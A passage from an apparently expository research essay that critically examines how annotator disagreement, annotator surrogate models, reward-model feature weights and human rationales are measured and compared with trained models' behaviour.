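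A positive coefficient for one algorithm need not mean that it favours the consensus. The simplest personal model predicts each annotator's own average and ignores everybody else's ratings, so it has no access to the consensus. Suppose most annotators flag the same 10% of comments as hateful, while a stricter annotator flags those and another 20% of all comments. The model predicts 0.1 for the typical annotator, with a squared error of 0.09, and 0.3 for the stricter one, with a squared error of 0.21. The error rises with disagreement because the stricter annotator's labels vary more and the model can't use the text to explain that variation.

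Careless labelling would produce the same correlation. Suppose everyone except Dana and Eli agrees on how to label 100 comments. Dana shares the common view but is inattentive, so each of her labels has a 20% chance of being wrong. Eli disagrees with the others on exactly 20 comments, all of which contain slurs that a group uses about itself. Both annotators have a disagreement score of about 0.2, and a model that predicts the common view for everyone has an error of about 0.2 on each of them.

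But a better model could get Eli's error down to zero by learning how he treats those slurs. For Dana, the lowest error it could reach is 0.16, by predicting a value between yes and no on every comment. The regression can't distinguish the model's failure to follow Eli, which might be a preference for the consensus, from its error on Dana, most of which is unavoidable.

### What repeat labels reveal

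Asking people to label some texts a second time would distinguish Dana from Eli. If the two attempts are independent, the lowest average squared error any model could have on a person's ratings is half the average squared difference between their first and second ratings. Dana would contradict herself on 32% of comments (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), so her minimum is 0.16. Eli would never contradict himself, so his is 0. Subtracting these minimums leaves errors of 0.04 for Dana and 0.20 for Eli, and a regression on the remaining errors would be a fairer test of whether algorithms neglect dissenters.

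The same idea works for a whole population. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses questions with two possible answers, such as which of two chatbot replies is better. With the answers coded as +1 and −1, each person's leaning m is the average answer they would give if asked the question many times. Across people, m has mean μ and variance τ. If τ is 0, everyone has the same leaning, and a larger τ means larger lasting differences between people.

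Two different people give different answers with probability (1 − μ²)/2. The same person, asked twice, gives different answers with probability (1 − the mean of m²)/2. Since τ is the mean of m² minus μ², subtracting one probability from the other gives

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2

Three populations that all split 50–50 on a question illustrate this:

| Population | Two people differ | One person differs on a repeat | Gap | τ |
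|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half choose A 10% of the time | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Half always choose A, half never do | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

If each person gave one anonymous answer, no statistical method could tell these populations apart, however many people answered. Most datasets record who gave each label, so researchers can look for patterns across texts, but these records don't show whether a person would answer the same question the same way again.

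People who have no preference but must choose may pick at random, and repeats cannot distinguish them from the case in the first row. Saravanan and colleagues show that measuring how common this is requires an option to abstain.

Estimating τ for a single question takes a lot of data. By their formula, about 880 repeated pairs and 3,500 single answers are enough to get within 0.2 of the true value with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, but datasets with three or five labels per text have far fewer answers per question. Averaging over many questions is more practical, because the identity also holds for averages.

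By a rough calculation, annotators' inconsistency with themselves could account for more than two-thirds of the disagreement between them. In the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, two annotators disagree 35.9% of the time about whether a comment is toxic at all. Xu and Jurgens cite a 25% rate of self-contradiction for other language tasks. If the toxicity annotators contradicted themselves at that rate, the gap between the two figures would be about 11 percentage points. The true share could be very different, since the figures come from different tasks.

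Some evidence points towards more lasting differences between annotators. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from annotators' stable tendencies and from pairs who consistently agreed or clashed, not just from ambiguous items. Other disagreement comes from how the work is organised. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) covers political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" at a steady rate, which fits the indirect way people voice criticism in these texts. In later batches they confused every pair of labels more often, which the researchers attribute to people labelling mechanically and at different times.

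The identity assumes that repeated answers are independent and that a person's leaning stays the same. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, making disagreement look more lasting than it is. Views can also drift. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The changes were systematic, because the expert went through much the same sequence of roles both times but started one step apart. Under the identity, such a change would count as noise, even if each reading was consistent in itself. Because the study covers one reader on an unusual task, it is more a reason to space repeats carefully than an estimate of how often people drift.

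A large τ doesn't prove a difference in values either. Saravanan and colleagues point out that annotators who consistently misread the task also produce lasting disagreement. For example, the DICES annotators who judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply may have done so every time.

### Low confidence and minority votes

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained a classifier on the majority labels of three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the majority label, averaged over the passes through the training data. Confidence was lower on posts where annotators had disagreed, with correlations between confidence and agreement of 0.37 to 0.45, although the training labels did not record the disagreement. People cleaning datasets often treat low confidence as a sign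 of a wrong label, but removing low-confidence posts from these datasets would disproportionately remove the contested ones.

Anand and colleagues then trained DisCo, a model that takes the post and the annotator's identity as input. Overall, DisCo was less confident about minority votes than about majority votes. This resembles the result from the 46 datasets and is just as ambiguous. They say the minority votes may be noisy or the architecture may be unable to learn them.

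The pattern reversed on posts where the first classifier had given the majority label a probability below 0.5. On these posts, DisCo was more confident about the minority votes, which the researchers take as evidence that it learns from votes that aggregation discards. Some of the examples support this interpretation. One post with the aggregated label "supportive" uses a homophobic slur and tells its target to burn in hell.

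But much of the reversal comes from how they selected the posts. With two labels, a classifier that gives the majority label a probability below 0.5 favors the minority label. The majority labels of these posts clash with the labels of similar posts, so a second model trained on the same texts would probably favor the minority label too. So DisCo favoring it is not strong evidence that DisCo has learned what distinguishes individual dissenters.

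A more direct test is whether DisCo confidently predicts different labels for the same post when only the annotator changes. It did so for a notable minority of contested posts in two datasets, but for only about 12% in the third. Anand and colleagues attribute the low figure to the third dataset's few labels per annotator, which averaged 17, compared with 64 and 479 in the others. Their explanation seems to conflict with the null result for sparsity, but it rests on a comparison of whole datasets, which also differed in their label sets and number of annotators. One could settle this by deleting a random share of an annotator's labels, retraining, and checking whether predictions for that annotator get worse, with separate results for annotators near the consensus and far from it.

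### When the average is the biased party

So far "error" has meant distance from a person's own labels, and "disagreement" has meant distance from other people's. Neither shows who is right. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) separates two senses of bias that people often confuse, statistical bias and prejudice. If researchers treat the mean label as the truth, an annotator far from the mean is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. A member of the group that a comment targets may understand it better than the other annotators do, in which case the mean may reflect their prejudice.

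Consistency can only rule out carelessness, since a prejudiced annotator can be as consistent as a well-informed one. Mixing in control texts so clear-cut that no reasonable person would disagree about them, as Fleisig and colleagues recommend, can also rule out carelessness, and nobody has to label anything twice. Eli would pass this check and Dana would often fail it.

These cases complicate the advice to dataset creators to increase agreement. Clearer instructions could help Dana pay attention to the right thing. But they could also require Eli to count every slur as hateful, which would lower his disagreement score and his prediction error while removing the judgment that the model had failed to learn.

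The disagreement score also depends on who else is in the annotator pool. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowdworkers about hate speech. A few activists among many crowdworkers would have high scores, and an algorithm that predicted their labels badly would appear to neglect unpopular opinions. If the researchers recruited mostly activists, the crowdworkers would have the high scores instead, even if each person's labels stayed the same.

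## Describing annotators and models by the same features

An error score for each annotator shows whose labels a model reproduces, but not what those people were reacting to. A surrogate model, a simple and readable imitation of one annotator's choices, can reveal, for instance, that a high error on Eli's labels comes from slurs. If all the surrogates use the same named features, a researcher can compare annotators feature by feature, and can in principle add the trained model to the comparison.

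### One surrogate per annotator

Oesterling and colleagues call their surrogates Annotator Policy Models. To get a list of features, they had GPT-4o pick out every safety-relevant word or phrase in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot answers. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.

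An embedding model then determines which concepts a text contains. It turns any text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the concepts closest to a text count as present, typically about ten. Every surrogate gets the same yes-or-no entries for a given text, so if the annotators labelled the same texts, any difference between their surrogates must come from their labels.

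One version of the surrogate is a logistic regression:

probability of "unsafe" = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃), with no w below 0

Here c is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, w is the concept's weight, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the sum into a probability. The constant b is negative, so a text with none of the relevant concepts counts as safe. A concept with weight w multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by e^w. In the examples Oesterling and colleagues give, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.328 for the annotator GPT-4o and 1.125 for the annotator Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. A mention of weapons therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.8 for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Qwen3-4B.

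The other version is a list of rules, which labels a text unsafe if it contains every concept in at least one rule. One of Qwen3-4B's rules flags every text about "drug consumption methods", nearly a quarter of the data. GPT-4o's rules flag these texts only if they also contain another concept, such as "substances".

To compare two annotators, the researchers list the rules, or the concepts with positive weights, that appear in only one of the two surrogates. This ignores the size of the weights. For GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, the comparison would pick out concepts such as "toxicity" and "precaution", all with weights below 0.17. It would miss the largest gap, on "materials and substances", because both surrogates use that concept (with weights of 0.16 and 0.44). Even that gap is hard to interpret, because the concept list also contains "substances" and "substance use", and a regression can move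 weight between overlapping concepts without changing its predictions much.

Some concepts also nearly restate the label. Oesterling and colleagues wanted features that record what a text contains and leave the judgment to the annotator. "Weaponry" does that, but the concept with the largest weight on a second dataset, WildGuardMix, is "offensive content". If we learn that an annotator calls offensive content unsafe, we still don't know much about what offends them.

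### Accuracy, planted differences and edited texts

The researchers first tried the method on five language models acting as annotators. On held-out BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the surrogates matched 71–83% of the labels. With the same concepts, they matched 74–80% on WildGuardMix, although the rule version flagged only 48–62% of the texts that the annotators had labeled unsafe.

Pairs of annotators disagreed with each other on only 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts, and the surrogates were wrong about as often, or more often. So a difference between two surrogates could come from errors in the imitation, even though the surrogates' figures look good for such simple models.

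The test with planted differences partly addresses this worry. In it, GPT-4o treated weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice" and drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". The concepts found only in Alice's surrogate all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons. Each instruction exempted about half of the dataset's subject matter, so this result shows that the method can find a large difference. A subtler instruction, such as treating weapons as safe only in texts about hunting, would better test how the method performs on real annotators.

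They also tested whether the surrogates predict how an annotator reacts to a changed text. For texts that an annotator had labelled unsafe, they gave GPT-4o the surrogate and the concepts it had detected. GPT-4o then made the smallest edit that should change the surrogate's prediction to "safe", and the annotator labelled the edited text. One edit changed instructions for shipping a bomb to instructions for shipping a gift. The annotators changed many of their labels, and the surrogates agreed with them on most of the edited texts.

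Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the surrogates capture what causes the annotators' decisions. But once an edit changes the bomb to a gift, almost any annotator would call the text safe, whatever the surrogate had identified. A fairer test would compare these edits with edits based on another annotator's surrogate. If Alice's labels changed just as often when the editor worked from Bob's surrogate, the edits would not show anything specific to Alice.

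Some edits left the dangerous content in place and only added a note that the text was fictional. The researchers count these as failures of the editor. These edits are also a problem for the surrogates, in which no feature can count towards safety. If an annotator changes its label because of a disclaimer, its surrogate can't represent the reason.

Oesterling and colleagues defend this ban by arguing that people call a text unsafe because of what is in it, and that without the ban the surrogates might learn nonsensical rules such as "safe if it mentions food". When a feature's opposite also matters, they suggest listing both as features, such as "model complies" and "model refuses".

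The ban on negative weights makes it harder to describe people who excuse some content because of its context. Eli doesn't count a slur as hateful when a group uses it about itself. An ordinary regression could give slurs a weight of 2 and self-reference a weight of −2. Under the ban, the regression can only lower Eli's weight on slurs, which makes him look tolerant of slurs in general. The rule version could describe him correctly, but only if "aimed at another group" were one of the listed features.

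### What the surrogates found in DICES

For human annotators, the researchers used the chatbot conversations in DICES. They made a new list of concepts, including some for the user's actions and some for the chatbot's, and had a small language model tag the conversations with these concepts. Then they compared the rules for each rater with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

This is how they found the raters who had mistakenly judged the user's message, and those who objected when the chatbot changed the subject. Others objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which can invite the user to continue. The experts called these replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

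To compare demographic groups, the researchers fitted rules to each group's majority labels. One rule, found only for college-educated raters, applied to a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. These raters considered the conversation unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less considered it safe.

To check that such rules reflect real differences, they computed what they call the unique rule contribution. Take all the conversations that group A labels unsafe and group B labels safe. Then

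URC(A, B) = (those where a rule unique to A applies and no shared rule does) / (all of them)

If there are 40 such conversations and A's unique rules alone account for 26 of them, the score is 0.65. The researchers report that unique rules tend to apply where groups disagree. Where scores were low, as for white raters, the unique rules were often another way of describing conversations that both groups had called unsafe.

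A high score is partly a result of the method, because the researchers fitted A's rules to the conversations that A calls unsafe. The formula also leaves out conversations on which the groups agree, so a rule that applied to nearly every conversation could score well. It would help to report how often the same rules apply to conversations that both groups call safe.

The group findings are best treated as hypotheses to test. The dataset has only 350 conversations, so a rule with three or four conditions may cover very few, and the paper illustrates the tea rule and the rule about the flat-earth believer with one conversation each. Group majorities also hide differences within each group, and those differences accounted for most of what Gordon and colleagues' system learned about individual raters. Oesterling and colleagues say that the surrogates show what annotators disagree about but not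 why.

They also suggest adding each group's unique rules to the majority's surrogate, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful. But since these rules can only add flags, a group that finds the majority too strict would have no influence on the combined model.

### Finding the features in pairs of answers

A surrogate can only use the features on its list. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives this list from the data. It studies datasets in which people choose the better of two answers, the kind of data developers use to train reward models.

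The researchers compute an embedding for each of the two answers, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites this difference as a few active features. The network has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgments correlate with the feature's values. Here the features mainly need to be readable and to predict choices, though researchers dispute how real such features are.

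The last step is a regression for each feature z, with the difference in length as a control:

probability that people choose answer A = σ(α + βz + γ × length difference)

Movva and colleagues distinguish what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both answers in every pair are equally religious, annotators' choices can't reveal a preference about religion. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction but compared different kinds of answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote deliberately diverse answers, which differed more in content.

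They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The effects below are changes in how often an answer wins, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
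| PRISM | won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A language model judged the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset so that the datasets could be compared directly. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would therefore receive contradictory evidence about jokes.

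The sustainability result shows that a feature's name can be misleading. The annotators seem to have disliked digressions about sustainability rather than environmentalism itself. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

The features predict choices moderately well. Their average AUC was 0.67, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model that read the full text scored 0.77. The researchers also compared the features with explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that many of the features are meaningful to people,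 though the researchers note that they can't tell whether a feature caused anyone's choice.

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the researchers could also let β vary between annotators. For each feature, they estimated the average weight and the standard deviation of individual annotators' weights. Annotators differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points, where the standard deviation was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most people preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

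Learning this one weight for each annotator, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by up to 1.1%. Each person's weight started at the overall average and moved away from it as evidence accumulated, so this method pulls estimates towards the consensus, as the personal offsets discussed earlier do. Named features also let a developer personalise formatting without personalising politics.

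### A bias term for each annotator

Annotators can also differ in how often they use each label. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) modelled this for 23 people who had labelled 35,108 tweets for five moral foundations. For the care foundation, for example, they could label a tweet as expressing care (the virtue), harm (the vice) or neither.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT to give each tweet three scores, one per label. An extra layer then adds three numbers that belong to the annotator and are the same for every tweet:

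annotator's scores = scores from the text + annotator's biases

Suppose a tweet's scores are 1 for care, 0 for harm and 2 for neither, which convert to probabilities of 24%, 9% and 67%. Adding an annotator's biases of 0.8, −0.3 and −0.5 changes the scores to 1.8, −0.3 and 1.5, and the probabilities to 54%, 7% and 40%. The model then predicts that this annotator will see care in the tweet, instead of neither care nor harm.

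The layer has only 69 numbers for each foundation, but it raised the average F1 score for individual labels from 62.6 to 66.8. A larger version, which gives each annotator their own weights on 256 unnamed features of the text, reached 72.8 but is much harder to interpret. The smaller layer's biases are easy to read. For example, annotators 5 and 6 both leaned towards seeing harm and away from seeing care. They differed on fairness, where annotator 6 chose the virtue label unusually often and annotator 5 avoided it.

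It is less clear that these numbers reflect moral perspectives. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with simple statistics of how often each person used each label, the model predicted about equally well. They argue that the learned biases contain more information than the label frequencies, because their sizes differ, but any extra information did not noticeably improve the predictions. A bias towards "harm" may just mean that someone uses the label often, whether out of conviction, caution or habit.

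This makes the bias-only layer a useful baseline for the more detailed surrogates. If it predicts an annotator's labels as well as a surrogate with hundreds of concepts does, there is little reason to use the concepts to explain those labels.

### Fitting the same features to the model's choices

All of these methods explain labels. The regressions have people's choices on the left-hand side (or, in the tests with Alice and Bob, a language model's choices as an annotator), and would give the same result whichever algorithm somebody later trained on the data. To learn about the algorithm, a researcher has to train a model, collect its choices on the same items, fit the same features to them and subtract:

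gap = weight for the model − weight for the annotators

Suppose people choose the better of two chatbot answers in each of many pairs, and some answers contain emoji. A researcher trains a reward model on most of the pairs and keeps the rest for testing. On the test pairs, the same regression gives emoji a weight of 0.2 when fitted to people's choices and 0.5 when fitted to the reward model's, a gap of 0.3. When two answers are otherwise equally good, people choose the one with emoji 55% of the time and the model chooses it 62% of the time.

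That seems to show that the model favors emoji more than people do, but it could also mean that the model is more consistent. People choose inconsistently, which lowers all of their weights. A reward model could learn people's preferences perfectly, including the 55% for emoji. If the researcher then recorded only which answer got the higher score, the model would appear to choose the emoji every time, and its weight for emoji would grow without limit.

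To avoid this, the researcher can use the model's probabilities. Reward models usually give each answer a score, and σ(score of A − score of B) is the predicted probability that people choose A. If these predictions are exactly right, fitting the regression to them gives the same weights as fitting it to people's choices, apart from sampling error.

Comparing the other weights also helps show whether a feature's relative importance has changed. For example, emoji might have a weight of 0.2 for people and 0.5 for the model. If directness has a weight of 0.4 for people and 1.0 for the model, both weights are 2.5 times as large for the model, and emoji still matter half as much as directness. If directness has a weight of 0.4 for both, the model gives emoji more relative importance than people do.

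### Studies that come close

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) carried out much of this comparison for five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to have more of it while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of versions, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

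On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's majority choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Greater consistency can't explain the change in sign, because it would make people's slight dislike look stronger rather than turn it into a liking. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting.

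The study doesn't fully isolate the algorithm's effect, though, because the people who judged the test pairs didn't label the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one answer used lists, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Some of the gap between the judges and the reward models may therefore be a disagreement between two sets of annotators. Because the study used majority votes, it also can't show whether the reward models agreed with a minority of the judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated each feature with choices separately, so the correlations are not weights from a joint regression.

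They also retrained reward models with extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one. This reduced the overall rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The training data therefore affect these preferences, but most of the conflict remained.

Other papers make only part of this comparison. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured features such as length and toxicity in the choices recorded in HH-RLHF. Preferred answers were only slightly longer, averaging 956 characters against 940 for rejected ones. They also explained a reward model's decisions with attribution scores for individual words, and discussed whether such models amplify biases in the data. But they didn't fit the same features to the model's choices, so they didn't measure amplification. *DSArena* (2026) collected 2,038 human votes on AI systems that analyze data. It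 examined which features of the systems' work were associated with winning and, separately, how people's preferences differed from language models' judgments.

Some researchers look for features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose scores depend on a small number of readable features. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features related to formatting in existing reward models and suppresses them without retraining. These methods describe only the model, because the features come from its internal activity, which annotators don't have. Comparing the model with annotators also requires measuring the same features in the texts and fitting them to people's choices.

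Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, compared models' internal activity with the feedback the models had received. In one experiment, they rewarded small language models for writing positive text. The reward came from a lexicon in which people had rated words from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew the exact feedback. They then trained a probe, a simple model that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to estimate how positively the language model represented each word.

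The estimates had almost no correlation with the lexicon. The rank correlations for three models were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and only the highest was statistically significant. For one model, the probe's value for "precious" was −0.81, compared with 2.7 in the lexicon. The same probe's values were too low for ten of the eleven words in a published sample, so part of the error is probably a general offset in the probe rather than a preference the model failed to learn. The probes got the sign right for 76–92% of words, depending on the model and on whether the word was positive or negative.

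On a coarser task, after training models on preferences for harmless or toxic answers, Marks and colleagues found that probes distinguished texts that deserved positive feedback from texts that deserved negative feedback at least 99.8% of the time. However, a language model may separate polite text from toxic text without this training. The researchers would need to compare the result with the same probe on the models before fine-tuning to show that the models learned the distinction from feedback.

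### What a gap in weights can show

The reward model discussed earlier has an emoji weight of 0.5, while people's average weight is 0.2. That average may not match any individual's weight. If half of the annotators have a weight of 0.5 and the other half −0.1, the model reflects the preferences of the first half but not the second. A researcher can detect this only by estimating a weight for each annotator, as Movva and colleagues did for bullet points.

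The gap of 0.3 also doesn't show that the algorithm is responsible. The training pairs may differ from the test pairs, or may happen to contain more choices by people who like emoji. To find out what the algorithm contributes, the researcher can train a second algorithm on the same pairs. Suppose its emoji weight is 0.3. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

(0.5 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2

The annotators' weight cancels out, so the difference between the algorithms is 0.2 whatever people prefer, provided that it is larger than the variation between training runs. The annotators' weights are still needed to see whose preferences each algorithm is closer to. Here, the second algorithm is closer to the average, and the first is closer to the half of the annotators who like emoji.

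We can't tell from this arithmetic how much of the second algorithm's remaining gap of 0.1 comes from the data. Every model comes from some algorithm, so there is no neutral algorithm to compare the second one with.

The models may also be responding to a feature that isn't on the list. Answers with emoji tend to be friendlier, so an apparent difference in how emoji affect scores may actually be a difference in how friendliness affects them. Adding friendliness to the regression would help if enough answers have one without the other. A more direct test is to remove the emoji from an answer, leave the words unchanged, and see how much each model's score changes.

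## Comparing the words a model relies on with the words annotators mark

Ana and Ben give the same label to every training comment, so their labels can't show that they follow different rules. If they also mark the words that led them to each label, we can see that Ana marks the swear word and Ben marks the attack. A researcher can compare these rationales with the words that get a trained model's highest attribution scores, without writing conflict cases first.

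### Token-level F1

Both of them would call this ten-word comment harmful: "Damn, you are a worthless idiot and nobody likes you." Ana marks "damn". Ben marks "worthless", "idiot", "nobody" and "likes". Suppose an explanation method gives its four highest scores to "damn", "idiot", "worthless" and "a", in that order. The annotators' marks are yes-or-no, so the researcher keeps only the top k words as the model's rationale. Then

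precision = share of the model's words that the annotator marked

recall = share of the annotator's words that are also in the model's rationale

token-level F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationales, scores overlap this way. With k = 3, the model's rationale is "damn", "idiot" and "worthless". Measured against Ben's words, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4, so F1 is 0.57. Measured against Ana's, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.50. The model looks slightly closer to Ben, although it gave its highest score to Ana's word. With k = 1, F1 would be 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

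One solution is to choose k according to how many words each annotator usually marks. If this comment is typical of both, k is 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben, and the F1 scores are 1 and 0.50. But these scores aren't comparable either, because random words match a long rationale better than a short one. One random word would get an average F1 of 0.10 against Ana, and four random words would get 0.40 against Ben. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. When both rationales contain the same share r of the words,

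kappa = (F1 − r) / (1 − r)

Ana's kappa is 1 and Ben's is only 0.17.

### Six groups of annotators and sixteen models

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) presented what they believe was the first collection of rationales that includes the annotators' demographics. Their analysis covers 744 people in six groups: Black, Latino and white annotators, each split into those under 36 and those over 37. The annotators worked on three datasets. They labelled sentences from reviews as positive or negative in DynaSent and SST-2, and answered multiple-choice common-sense questions in CoS-E.

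Each person labelled about ten items and marked the words that supported their choice. Every item got one rationale from each group. The researchers compared rationales only on items where all six annotators had chosen the same label, which left 209, 152 and 161 items. Like Ana and Ben, these annotators agreed on the label but may have had different reasons.

The researchers then fine-tuned 16 models on each dataset, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These are old models with well under a billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current language models. The researchers used two attribution methods to identify the words each model relied on. Attention rollout combines a network's attention weights across its layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the words. For each group, k was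 the sentence length times the average share of words the group marked.

On the reviews, the words the models relied on generally overlapped more with those marked by older annotators, and the paper concludes that models align best with "older and/or white annotators". With LRP, the average F1 was 0.29, and the average gap between a model's best and worst group was 0.054. Larger models predicted labels more accurately, but in most tests they overlapped less with people's rationales. A model that agreed well with a group's labels did not necessarily match that group's rationales.

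The one exception to the age pattern was SST-2, where the models matched younger white annotators better than older ones. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because SST-2 consists of film reviews, whose informal language is more familiar to younger people.

### How many words each group marked

The exception has a simpler explanation. The appendix lists the share of words that each group marked:

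| Dataset | Annotators | Older group marked | Younger group marked | Closer to the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Black | 33.7% | 32.5% | older |
| DynaSent | Latino | 31.5% | 29.8% | older |
| DynaSent | white | 34.7% | 29.1% | older |
| SST-2 | Black | 32.1% | 25.1% | older |
| SST-2 | Latino | 30.7% | 27.8% | older |
| SST-2 | white | 29.1% | 32.7% | younger |

In all six comparisons, the models were closer to the group that marked more words, which is what we would expect from random words.

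The size of the gap also fits this explanation. The groups that marked the most and the fewest words differed in the share they marked by 5.6 percentage points on DynaSent, 7.6 on SST-2 and 2.2 on CoS-E. Randomly chosen words would therefore produce an average gap of about 0.05, close to the 0.054 the researchers found. CoS-E, where the groups marked similar amounts, is also the dataset where they saw no big group differences.

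The average F1 of 0.29 is also about what random words would get. People marked 30% to 33% of the words, so chance is around 0.3, or a little less because the number of marked words varies between sentences. Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the cut-off, but they don't report a score for random words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.22 on its own data for random rationales of the same length as the human ones.

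The models' words could still match one group's rationales better than another's for reasons other than length. Some models did better than chance, such as DistilRoBERTa with an F1 of 0.36, and a real difference between groups could coincide with the difference in length. But the published averages give little evidence of a real difference. Using the same k for every group wouldn't solve the problem, because random words would still match longer rationales better. The researchers would need to recompute the comparison with kappa, or subtract the score that random words get on each sentence.

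*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses kappa for this reason. Brandl and Eberle tested four newer models (Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B), partly on the same SST-2 rationales. They asked each model to classify a sentence and then list the words that supported its answer. On English reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. If people mark 30% of the words, that corresponds to an F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7, so the models clearly did better than chance. But a model can list sensible words without relying on them. Brandl and Eberle also merged the annotators' rationales into one per sentence, so we can't tell from their scores whose rationales the models matched.

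### Annotators who are close to everyone else

Another problem, besides chance, is that some groups' rationales are more typical than others'. Jakobsen and colleagues also compared each group's rationales with rationales drawn at random from the other five groups. On average, white annotators' rationales were the most similar to other people's, and young Black annotators' were less similar, especially on the reviews. A model that picked the words most people mark would therefore match white annotators better, even if nothing in its training favoured them.

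Studies of labels show the same pattern. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, algorithms made smaller errors when predicting the labels of people who agreed with others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that how much people disagreed about an item was by far the strongest predictor of whether a language model agreed with an annotator. Different models tended to agree with the same demographic groups within a dataset, but those groups differed between datasets.

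A researcher can test this explanation by building a consensus rationale for each group from the words that the other five groups marked most often. Suppose the consensus has a kappa of 0.50 with older white annotators and 0.40 with young Black annotators, and a model has kappas of 0.30 and 0.20 with the same groups. Both gaps are 0.10, so the model's higher agreement with the older white annotators may only reflect their closeness to the consensus. If the model's kappas were instead 0.30 and 0.05, closeness to the consensus would not explain the gap well.

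Collecting more rationales from each person would also help. With about ten items per annotator and one rationale per group for each item, it is hard to tell whether a difference belongs to a group or to a few of its members. The groups were also less clear-cut than they look, because many people, especially Latino participants, gave a different ethnicity in the survey from the one on their recruitment profile. The researchers replaced these participants.

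### Deleting the marked words

Overlap measures only plausibility. The researcher can test whether a model relies on the words that Ana or Ben marked by deleting them. Deleting "damn" leaves a comment that attacks someone but doesn't swear, and deleting Ben's four words leaves one that swears but doesn't attack anyone, so either deletion turns a training comment into a conflict case.

Suppose the model gives the full comment a 0.90 probability of being harmful, which falls to 0.40 without Ana's word and to 0.80 without Ben's words. The model then relies more on Ana's word than on Ben's, whatever the attribution scores were. The researcher should also delete random words for comparison, one at a time and four at a time, because removing more words usually changes the prediction more.

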